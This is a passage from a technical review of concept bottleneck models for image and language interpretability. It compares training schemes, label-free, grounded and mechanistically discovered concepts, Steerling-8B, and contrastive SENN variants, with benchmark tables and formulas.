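- **Independent:** the encoder minimises L_c(c(x), c*), and the label predictor minimises L_y(q(c*), y). The label predictor sees only true concepts in training but receives the encoder's estimates in use.
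- **Sequential:** the encoder learns as before. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs by minimising L_y(q(c(x)), y), so it can discount concepts that the encoder often gets wrong.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising L_y(q(c(x)), y) + λL_c(c(x), c*).

λ sets how much weight training gives to the concept labels. At zero, the labels have no effect and the network is an ordinary one. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Of the values that kept the concepts accurate, these gave the best final accuracy.

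The knee data came from 4,172 patients, with grades from 0 to 3. Errors for knees are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better throughout.

| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

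The concept layer did not reduce performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by more than six percentage points unless the model was trained jointly. Joint training lets the encoder adjust its concept values to suit species classification, which also allows extra information into the concepts.

The knee result has a weakness much like that of the species-wide bird labels. Apart from joint space narrowing, radiologists had recorded the features only for participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers set them to zero for everyone else. A network could therefore get many concept labels right by recognising a healthy knee.

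Concept labels can also reduce the number of training images a network needs. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential CBM did as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of the input and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With enough data, the independent CBM's excess error (the part above unavoidable noise), divided by that of a direct model, is at most

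((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise variances of the concepts and the label. Suppose there is one concept per 100 input values. If the concepts have a tenth of the label's noise variance, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If they are as noisy as the label, it is about 0.5. The calculation favours the CBM, though, because it assumes that the concepts contain everything that bears on the label.

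In another experiment, each bird species had its own type of background in training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for testing. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the background a poor predictor of it.

### What corrections add

The main attraction of named concepts is that a person can correct them. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying true values from the dataset into the network. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

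Independent training gave the worst knee grades without corrections and the best when all ten concept values were correct, because its label predictor had learned from true values. Corrections helped less when the label predictor had a single linear layer instead of three layers, though the two versions were about equally accurate before corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference, which is awkward for the view because the linear predictor is the one whose weights a person can read.

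For birds, related attributes were corrected together, because a person looking at a wing can name its colour instead of answering yes or no for every colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected.

Both results are probably optimistic. Radiologists use the knee features to assign the grade, so giving the network the true features almost gives it the grade by definition. The bird corrections used the species-wide labels, which help identify the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that real experts would also make mistakes. They considered it possible that a radiologist and a CBM together could beat either alone, but did not test this with people.

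### Borrowing concept labels from another dataset

This approach depends on concept labels, which most datasets lack. Specialists have to label medical images, and non-specialists often disagree about labels. Some workers who labelled the birds called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided labelling the training images. They start with a finished network and freeze it. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images from any dataset that has the right labels, one image with the concept and one without. A linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, finds the boundary between their features h(x). The vector vᵢ at right angles to this boundary becomes the concept's direction, and the concept's value for a new image is

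cᵢ(x) = h(x)·vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

The label predictor, a weighted sum, is the only part left to train. It is trained on the original task with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

One network classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its training images had no concept labels, so the researchers took eight concepts from another collection of skin images. The resulting concept model gave high weights for malignancy to "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks", in line with medical knowledge. A dermatologist could check this by reading the eight weights. The concept model scored 0.947 and the original network 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a different set of lesions, the concept model scored 0.736 and the original network 0.821.

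If no labelled examples exist, the direction can come from the concept's name. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, encodes images and text in the same space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction for stripes. The backbone must then be CLIP's own image encoder. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil".

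They also tested whether people could improve a model by removing concepts from a readable list. In each of nine tasks, one class always appeared with the same unrelated object during training. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the highest weights for that class and removed those that made no sense. They took about 34 seconds per task and saw no accuracy figures. Accuracy on test images without the unrelated object rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas removing concepts at random lowered it slightly. Retraining on images like the test images raised accuracy to 82.4%, so the edits gave about half the gain of retraining without any new data.

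### Letting a language model write the list

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated both the naming and the labelling of concepts, using a method that works with any backbone.

First, the language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising the bird. The prompt includes two worked examples, one of which describes a goldfish with "bright orange color" and "a small, round body". For the woodpecker, GPT-3 might list "a red head", "a head that is red", "a woodpecker", "a drumming sound" and "a strong bill for drilling into tree bark".

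Filters then shorten the combined list for all species:

- Phrases of more than 30 characters go, which removes the bill even though it is a useful clue.
- Phrases too similar to a class name go, because "it is a woodpecker because it is a woodpecker" explains nothing.
- Near-duplicates go, so only one of the two red heads stays.
- Phrases that score poorly with CLIP even on their five best-matching training images go. This should catch the drumming sound.

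Next, CLIP scores every remaining phrase against each of the roughly 5,900 training photographs, and these scores become the surrogate labels. The backbone, already trained to recognise bird species, stays frozen. Training fits a single matrix W that turns the backbone's features h(x) into concept values, c(x) = Wh(x).

For "a red head", let a be the list of concept values across all the photographs and p the list of CLIP scores. The method rescales each list to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry and maximises the cosine similarity of the results:

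sim = (a³·p³) / (‖a³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing turns a score of 3 into 27 and leaves a score of 1 unchanged, so the photographs that CLIP matches most strongly with the phrase count most. The method drops any concept whose similarity on held-out photographs is below 0.45, which left 211 concepts for birds.

Finally, the label predictor learns from the species labels, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per species. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the concept "a red head" contributed most to the correct answer, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supported it.

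The language model matters most for specialised classes. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead took the concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used, accuracy at classifying birds fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has no useful information on names like "Groove billed Ani".

A person can review the list of concepts, correct a concept's value or change a weight. One network mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, and setting the concept "a hat" to zero fixed the answer. On ImageNet, five manual changes to the weights corrected 38 validation answers but made 17 correct ones wrong. Nobody can repair the encoder this way, because everything before the concept values is still a black box. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human concept labels where they exist, for instance in medicine.

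### Labels that point to a place in the image

CLIP scores each concept against the whole picture, so a red flower behind a bird could raise the score for "a red head". *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) also found that label-free models include some concepts no picture can show, such as "loud music".

Their method still gets its candidate concepts from a language model, but the labels come from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image. For a photograph of the woodpecker, the detector searches for each feature listed for that species and gives every box a confidence score. The concept label is 1 if at least one box passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method removes concepts that never get a box.

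The backbone again stays frozen while the concept layer learns these yes-or-no labels. Some training images are crops around a single box, labelled only with that box's concept, so a crop might show a red head without the rest of the bird. The label predictor is trained last. A person can check the concept labels more directly than CLIP scores by seeing whether the box is in the right place.

A less visible weakness of the procedure is that the detector looks only for features listed for the species in the photograph. If "black wings" is on the crow's list but not the woodpecker's, every woodpecker gets a 0 for it, even one with plainly black wings. The labels therefore partly encode the species, as the majority-vote labels in CUB did.

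Srivastava and colleagues also limit how many concepts a person has to read. They count the nonzero weights for each class and train the label predictor to average five per class. Showing only the five largest weights of a model with many more leaves out weights that can affect its answers. When they kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's answers changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM.

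### Better lists and a few expert labels

Work since 2025 has tried to make the lists shorter and better matched to the images. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, PS-CBM, that gives the language model GPT-4o example images along with each class name. To vary the examples, PS-CBM starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen.

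Separate concept lists for each class produce many duplicates, while a single pool for all classes lets irrelevant concepts affect a class. PS-CBM merges concepts whose CLIP scores follow nearly the same pattern across the training images. It finds the concept with the most near-duplicates, keeps it, removes the duplicates and repeats. The kept concept belongs to every class that had any of the merged concepts. A cap limits how many concepts each class can have that no other class shares. On CIFAR-10, cars and trucks shared "headlights", and only birds had "a beak".

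Training then proceeds much as in VLG-CBM, with a frozen backbone and yes-or-no labels, except that the labels come from CLIP. An image gets a 1 only if the concept belongs to its class and CLIP's score passes a threshold, so these labels partly encode the class as well. The merging also depends on CLIP, so the method treats two properties as one if CLIP cannot distinguish them in the training images, regardless of what their names mean.

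Across 11 datasets PS-CBM used 545 concepts on average, compared with 732 for VLG-CBM, and was also more accurate. Zhao and colleagues propose a score that rewards this economy:

CEA = accuracy / (log_b k)^0.25

Here k is the number of concepts and b is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell all the classes apart. For 200 species b is 8, since 2⁸ = 256. A network with 512 concepts and 70% accuracy scores 53%, because log₈ 512 = 3, 3^0.25 ≈ 1.32 and 70 / 1.32 ≈ 53. With eight concepts and the same accuracy it would score 70%. But eight concepts that separate 200 species would amount to an arbitrary code, so a high score does not mean people can understand the concepts.

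Other researchers have returned to using a small number of human labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, argue that a vision-language model may label individual images badly and still place similar images close together. They have an expert label a few hundred images, then extend those labels to other images with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a concept's value for a new image mainly from the labelled images nearest to it. The method also measures how uncertain each estimate is, which helps to choose the concepts the expert should label next.

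With 340 annotated bird images, about 7% of the training set, the method reached an average F1 score of 0.82 for the concepts using CLIP's features. A CBM trained on all the concept labels scored 0.86, and a label-free one scored 0.48. This method also keeps the encoder frozen, and it directs the expert's effort to where the surrogate labels are weakest.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) extends named concepts to news articles with pictures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lists concepts that distinguish the news categories. CLIP scores them against the picture, a separate language encoder scores them against the text, and the sum of the two scores becomes the surrogate label. Here the whole network, including the backbone, is trained jointly. The basic version put 98.1% of articles in the right category, compared with 98.5% for the same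 backbone without a concept layer. Because the two scores are added, a high value for "stadium" does not show whether the stadium was in the photograph or the text, which makes an explanation harder to check.

The list of concepts can also change after training. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes how to delete a concept without retraining the network from scratch, by estimating what the weights would have been if training had never included that concept.

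### What the list leaves out

Those who favor learned concepts object that all these methods use a fixed list, which omits whatever nobody thought to name. The list may also omit things that do have names. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of 18 clinical knee features, including cysts, because at least 95% of the X-rays did not show them and the network could not learn them. The network's explanations therefore cannot include cysts, even when a patient has one.

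Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with a list of 4,505 concepts for ImageNet. Their network mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider because no concept on the list distinguished the two. Sawada and Nakamura's hybrid model classified birds better after they added only 16 unnamed concepts, which suggests that such omissions are common.

Supporters of naming concepts in advance reply that an unnamed concept may improve the model's answer but explains little. The hybrid model's unnamed concept mixes signs, signals and cars. A passenger who sees a value of 0.8 for it learns nothing about why the car stopped, and can't tell whether 0.8 is right and so can't correct it.

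Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the named concepts but add a second, unexplained path from the features to the answer, trained last to make up for what the concepts miss. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that such a path makes the explanation less faithful, since part of the answer no longer passes through the concepts. The path also weakens human control. When Yuksekgonul's team removed misleading concepts, such as "dog" as evidence for "table", and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy rose by 9.3 points without the extra path but only 5.8 points with it, probably because the path still carried information about the removed concepts.

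Concept embedding models instead give each named concept a whole list of numbers, which leaves room for unnamed information inside the concept itself.

When an error reveals a missing concept, someone can also add it to the list and retrain the concept layer and label predictor, without changing the frozen backbone. This works only for differences that people can describe. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of two snake species whose fine patterns differ in ways that are hard to put into words.

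## The view that concepts should be found in a trained network and then named

A network that can tell two similar snakes apart must already respond to the difference in their patterns, even if nobody has listed that difference as a concept. On this view, researchers should look for concepts inside the trained network, name the ones they find and then make the prediction depend on them.

Concepts taken from an image network should not include properties that an image can't show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models included "warm to the touch" in lists of concepts for skin lesions. A strong network may also have learned useful concepts that no expert would list. The paper gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, from which researchers extracted concepts that they then taught to grandmasters.

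In this approach, researchers train an ordinary network on the task without any constraint and then search it for concepts, whereas SENN learns its concepts while it learns the task.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

The simplest approach is to look for concepts in the individual units of h(x), but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units (the superposition hypothesis). Each concept would then be a direction, meaning a pattern across many units. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover these directions.

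Its encoder turns the features h(x) into m new values, u₁(x) to uₘ(x), and sets any negative ones to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the features from m learned vectors. Leaving out a constant offset, the rebuilt features are

ĥ(x) = u₁(x)v₁ + … + uₘ(x)vₘ

Training minimises the average over all images of

‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ(u₁(x) + … + uₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large values and drives most values to zero. Neither term uses labels.

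Suppose h(x) has two numbers and the autoencoder has three vectors: (1, 0) for red lights, (0, 1) for pedestrians and (0.6, 0.8) for cyclists. A street frame has the features (3, 4). The decoder can rebuild these features exactly from a "red light" value of 3 and a "pedestrian" value of 4, or from a "cyclist" value of 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second.

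This preference usually makes sense, because a scene contains only a few of the things a network can recognise. But if the frame showed both a red light and a pedestrian, the lower-loss solution would be wrong. The loss also doesn't depend on whether people can understand the units, so someone has to check that separately.

### Naming each unit with the nearest word

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) used this method to build DN-CBM, a concept model on top of CLIP. They trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a large collection of web images, without using the captions.

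Rao and colleagues named the units using CLIP's shared space for images and text. They encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each unit i the word whose encoding had the highest cosine similarity to the unit's vector vᵢ, which is what the decoder produces when only unit i is active. This is like captioning an image that contains only one concept.

The unit values then serve as the concepts c(x), and a sparse label predictor computes the answer from them. Because the units and their names stay fixed, the same concept layer works for several tasks, and only the label predictor needs training for each new task.

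In 2024, DN-CBM lost little accuracy compared with a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, it reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for the linear classifier and 67.5% for a label-free CBM. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, DN-CBM reached 53.5% and the linear classifier reached 53.4%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, where DN-CBM reached 67.5% and the linear classifier reached 70.3%.

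Many of the explanations were sensible. For two pictures of junkyards, the most important concept was "corrosion", followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, which matched what each picture showed. For a glacier, the concepts included "alps" and "everest". These are places the scene resembles, so a reader who took them literally would be misled.

The names were also accurate enough to help correct the model. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds on pictures in which every bird had the matching background. When they kept only the concepts about birds, accuracy on test pictures with mixed backgrounds rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. For waterbirds on land, it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%.

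### Naming and labelling with a multimodal model

DN-CBM works only with CLIP because it relies on CLIP's shared space to name concepts. De Santis and colleagues removed this restriction with M-CBM (mechanistic concept bottleneck model), which starts from any trained image network. They tested it on CUB, ImageNet and ISIC2018, a collection of skin lesion images in seven classes. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) describes the method.

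De Santis and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's features, with 512 units each for birds and skin lesions and 8,192 for ImageNet. They removed units that almost never activate, provided this barely affected the network's performance. When they put the autoencoder's reconstructed features back into the original network, it kept about 98% of its accuracy on birds and 97% on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the units contain nearly everything the network uses, but it doesn't show that anyone can name them.

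Next, the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 names each unit. It receives ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Five of the images that don't are as similar as possible to the ones that do, so the name has to capture a fine difference. The prompt forbids class names, and a merging step combines names that mean almost the same thing. This left 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

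De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis about its unit, so they train a new concept layer instead of using the units themselves as concepts. The layer learns from surrogate labels made by GPT-4.1, which marks each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. As in VLG-CBM, the backbone stays frozen and the label predictor is sparse. The concept list comes from the original network, but what each concept responds to in the finished model depends on GPT-4.1's labels.

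*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a related method for CLIP, in which a multimodal model also names the units from the images that activate them most. A language model then scores the candidate concepts, and the method drops those with low scores.

### Limiting how many concepts count

An explanation with 278 concepts is too long to read, so De Santis and colleagues control the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and each possible answer, they take the absolute value of every concept's contribution, θᵢcᵢ(x), and find the smallest number of concepts that make up 95% of the total. NCC is the average of this number over all images and answers.

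In the driving example, the contributions have sizes of 1.80, 0.20 and 0.15. "Red light" and "pedestrian" together supply only 93% of the total, so all three concepts are needed and the count is three. De Santis and colleagues adjust the penalty on the label predictor's weights to reach a chosen NCC.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limited the number of nonzero weights per class. With seven types of skin lesion and an average of five weights each, a model can use at most 35 concepts. NCC has no such cap, which helps when pictures of one class look very different, such as a peeled pineapple and one in a field. At an NCC of five, M-CBM still gave nonzero weights to 271 of its 278 bird concepts. MIT overstates the limit when it says the method uses only five concepts for each prediction, because five is an average and the other concepts can still contribute a little.

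The table gives accuracy at an NCC of five. De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM so that its detector searched for every concept in every image, which keeps class information out of the concept labels. They did not run this version on ImageNet because it would have taken about 300 GPU-days.

| Network | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
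| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, changed version | 69.1% | 64.6% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM with CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM was the most accurate concept model on all three datasets, but it was three to seven points less accurate than the original network. "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours", De Santis told MIT.

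The comparison is somewhat unfair to DN-CBM on birds and skin lesions, because DN-CBM had to use CLIP while M-CBM used backbones trained on those tasks. But the ImageNet result still weakens the earlier case for DN-CBM. Rao and colleagues had reported 79.5% accuracy with the same CLIP encoder, but without this limit on contributing concepts. Much of that accuracy evidently came from small contributions by too many concepts for a reader to follow.

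M-CBM's explanations are also easier to read. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, M-CBM relied mainly on "black mask across eyes", followed by "gray body with white underparts". DN-CBM misclassified the same bird as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, and its top five concepts included "kramer" and "flea".

### When the name does not fit

Names like "kramer" result partly from the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues found that their method had named two units "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each unit got the correct name. When they instead removed the word "bridge", the nearest words were "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these kinds.

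A larger vocabulary can't help if a unit has no clear theme. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most activated each unit and asked whether the images had something in common and whether the unit's name fitted. The units did better than CLIP's own units. But the themes were less clear for units whose vectors were further from their assigned words, and some units had a clear theme but the wrong name.

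They also compared the names with human labels on a set of scenes, using the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. The units scored 18.3 out of 100, while searching directly for the labelled attributes with CLIP scored 22.0. The scores may be low partly because a unit can represent something real that the human list lacks.

Showing a multimodal model the images allows more precise names but causes other errors. In M-CBM, some concept names for moles mentioned skin tone, probably because highlighting the skin around a mole slightly changed the skin's appearance and GPT-4.1 misidentified the change as a property of the skin.

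De Santis and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's labels against the human attribute labels in CUB. The two matched in 69.5% of cases when the model was given 25 images at once, and in 74.0% when it was given one at a time. The human labels also contain errors, so the true accuracy is uncertain. Labelling one image at a time would have raised the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250.

In another check, they replaced five of the 25 reference images for an attribute with images of a different attribute. This hardly affected the labels, so GPT-4.1 seems to rely on the name more than the images. That protects against stray images, but a wrong name produces a concept that fits the name and no longer matches the unit in the original network.

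Much therefore depends on the model that names the concepts. When the open-weight model InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1, the names were more generic and more of them merged, which left 1,768 concepts for ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. The original networks had not changed, so the difference came from how well the two models named and labelled the concepts in them.

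Even a good name may describe only part of what a unit does. Both checking methods use the images that activate a unit most, and the active examples that GPT-4.1 labels are mainly such images too. A unit called "black mask across eyes" could also respond weakly to dark crowns in thousands of other pictures. Training a new concept layer on the labels reduces this problem, because the finished concept doesn't have to copy the unit's weaker responses. But the new layer can still learn to use a feature that merely appears alongside the mask.

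M-CBM scored 0.90 at predicting its own concept labels on new bird photographs, where 0.5 is chance. The modified VLG-CBM scored 0.62 on its own concepts. Since GPT-4.1 also labelled M-CBM's test images, M-CBM's score shows that the network can learn GPT-4.1's labels, whether or not they are correct.

### Whether another run would find the same concepts

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different sets of vectors may reconstruct the features about equally well. One run might produce a single unit for bridges, while another produces separate units for arch and suspension bridges. If the concepts change from run to run, it is harder to argue that they are the ones the network uses.

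The M-CBM results don't settle this. De Santis and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, and accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but every run used the same annotations and therefore the same list of concepts. They also found no single set of training settings that worked for every dataset, and chose settings partly by whether the units seemed interpretable. So people make some judgements about what counts as a concept before they name any.

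### Whether the answer depends on the names

In M-CBM, the label predictor receives only the concept values, so no other information can affect its prediction. A concept's value may still include information that its name doesn't cover, because the concept layer computes it from all the features in h(x).

De Santis and colleagues tested how much the names matter by replacing the bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza". GPT-4.1 labelled images for these phrases, and the rest of the training stayed the same. At an NCC of three to five, the real concepts gave higher accuracy, though the meaningless phrases still did much better than chance. At ten or more, the meaningless phrases did about as well as the real concepts. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the concepts named in its explanation.

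### Language models with a concept layer

Generating text through a layer of concepts is harder than classifying images through one, because almost any property of a text can affect the next word. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a concept layer to trained language models. They took the concepts from ChatGPT's suggestions or the dataset's labels rather than extracting them from the models.

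In Sun and colleagues' text classifier, every prediction passes through the concepts. A separate model scores how well each concept fits each text, and these scores stand in for concept labels. They set a score to zero if ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. On film reviews, this raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1%, close to the 94.6% of an ordinary model. But, as with VLG-CBM, the labels partly encode the class, so a positive restaurant review that complains about the price can get a zero for "overpriced".

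The concept still had a recognisable effect. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from a model trained on Yelp reviews, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices.

To generate text, Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and very few concepts. The version trained on news had four: world, sport, business and technology. The values of four concepts can't determine the next word, so the model also has a second layer without named concepts, and the final layer combines the two. The concepts can explain why a sentence is about sport, but the choice between "striker" and "goalkeeper" depends mostly on the unnamed layer.

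This bypass could also learn the topic, which would leave the four concepts without influence. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the topic from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. They then tested whether setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero produced text on the chosen topic. This worked 85% of the time for news, compared with 52% without the extra training. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the figures were 76% and 21%.

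The concept layer detected topics about as well as an ordinary classifier, but the generated text was often less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity was 13.0 for restaurant reviews, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model, and 18.3 for news, compared with 12.5. They consider such differences small because perplexity can reach about 500 when text is not fluent.

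Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the idea on a much larger scale, to a language model with 8 billion parameters that had a concept layer from the start of training. The model has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels and about 100,000 learned without them, and a residual carries whatever the concepts leave out. The contributions of the concepts and the residual add up to the score of each possible next word, so a user can see or change the effect of a single concept.

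Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and its average score on seven benchmarks was higher than those of LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two older models of similar size. It scored 0.96 at detecting its labelled concepts, where 0.5 is again chance.

People had to identify the other concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of interpretable ones, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. The model also learned a separate concept for broken Unicode characters, which a designer would be unlikely to list.

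On new text, the concepts accounted for more than 84% of the contribution to the model's predictions, and removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The bypass therefore seems to matter much less than in a model with four concepts. But the 84% includes the 100,000 concepts learned without labels, so the share from concepts with known meanings could be considerably smaller.

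## Whether contrastive losses make learned concepts better

SENN relies on a decoder to keep its concepts informative, but this also makes them encode details that aren't useful in an explanation. A contrastive loss instead compares images, and is lower when related images have similar concept values and unrelated images have different ones. This is meant to make the concepts capture what related images have in common and leave out the rest.

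### Two losses on concept values

The supervised contrastive loss treats images as related if they have the same label. For image i, let P be the other images with the same label and A all the other images, whatever their label. The loss is

L_SC = −(1/|P|) Σ_(p in P) log [ exp(c(xᵢ)·c(xₚ)/τ) / Σ_(a in A) exp(c(xᵢ)·c(xₐ)/τ) ]

The dot product measures how similar two lists of concept values are. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

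Suppose τ is 1 and we compare a "stop" frame with another "stop" frame and two "forward" frames. If its dot product is 2 with the other "stop" frame and 0 with each "forward" frame, the fraction is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79, and the loss is 0.24. If all three dot products are 0, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10.

Barlow Twins needs no labels. It makes an altered copy of every image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. Let R_jk be the correlation, across all the images, between concept j in the originals and concept k in the copies. The loss is

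L_BT = Σ_j (1 − R_jj)² + λ Σ_j Σ_(k≠j) R_jk²

The first part of the loss is zero when every concept agrees perfectly across the two views, and the second is zero when different concepts are uncorrelated. For two concepts with R₁₁ = 0.9, R₂₂ = 0.8, R₁₂ = R₂₁ = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, the first part is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the second is 0.1 × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.072, and the loss is 0.122.

Researchers usually group Barlow Twins with contrastive methods, although it reduces the correlation between concepts rather than separating the representations of different images. This suits a short explanation, where a second concept for "red light" would be redundant. But some things, such as pedestrians and crossings, often appear together, so accurate concepts for them would be correlated and the loss would penalise them.

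### Contrastive concepts for driving

In *C-SENN*, Sawada and Nakamura added both losses to their modified SENN (M-SENN). They had found M-SENN's concepts hard to interpret on street scenes and attributed this to its discriminator, whose true-or-false judgements do little to keep similar images close together.

Their second view comes from the object detector that already supplies the features h(x). The detector draws boxes around the objects in a frame, and white noise replaces everything outside the boxes and a small margin around them. A concept that relied on the sky would change between the two views, so training favours concepts that depend on objects and their immediate surroundings. The masked copies also count as same-label examples in the supervised contrastive loss. After training, the network receives the unmasked frame.

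The complete objective is

L_y + βL_θ + λ_SC L_SC + λ_BT L_BT

where L_y is the error on the actions and L_θ is M-SENN's stability penalty. The weights are β = 0.01, λ_SC = 1 and λ_BT = 0.001. The discriminator is gone, because Sawada and Nakamura considered the supervised contrastive loss a substitute for it. They gave the network 21 concepts, as many as BDD-OIA has labelled reasons, but did not train it on those labels.

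| Network (F1 scores) | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| CBM | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

C-SENN scored higher than M-SENN on every action. It scored higher than the CBM, which had learned from the human reasons, on stopping and right turns, but lower on the other two actions. The mean scores of C-SENN and the CBM differ by only 0.008, and the table gives one score per network with no range from repeated runs. The table also omits the hybrid of named and unnamed concepts, for which Sawada and Nakamura had reported 0.658. It doesn't list accuracy with only one of the two losses, so the improvement over M-SENN could come from either loss or from the masking.

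### The black-box baseline

The most surprising number in the table is 0.367, the score for a network without concepts. Sawada and Nakamura conclude from it that generating concepts improves accuracy, but published scores for other black-box networks on BDD-OIA don't support that conclusion.

Xu and colleagues used the same kind of object detector as C-SENN. When they trained their network on actions alone, its mean F1 was 0.632, slightly above C-SENN's. Training it on reasons as well raised the score to 0.718. The only network in their study that did about as badly as C-SENN's baseline was ResNet-101, a general image classifier given frames shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. It scored 0.392 and, like C-SENN's baseline, nearly always failed on turns, with F1 scores of about 0.1.

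C-SENN uses only features of the whole scene, while Xu's network also uses features of individual objects, so the comparison is inexact. A version of Xu's network restricted to whole-scene features scored 0.679, though, like the full network, it was trained on the reasons. Sawada and Nakamura's earlier study listed this version's score as 0.392, but Xu and colleagues report that number for ResNet-101. The mix-up may explain why a baseline of 0.367 did not look suspicious.

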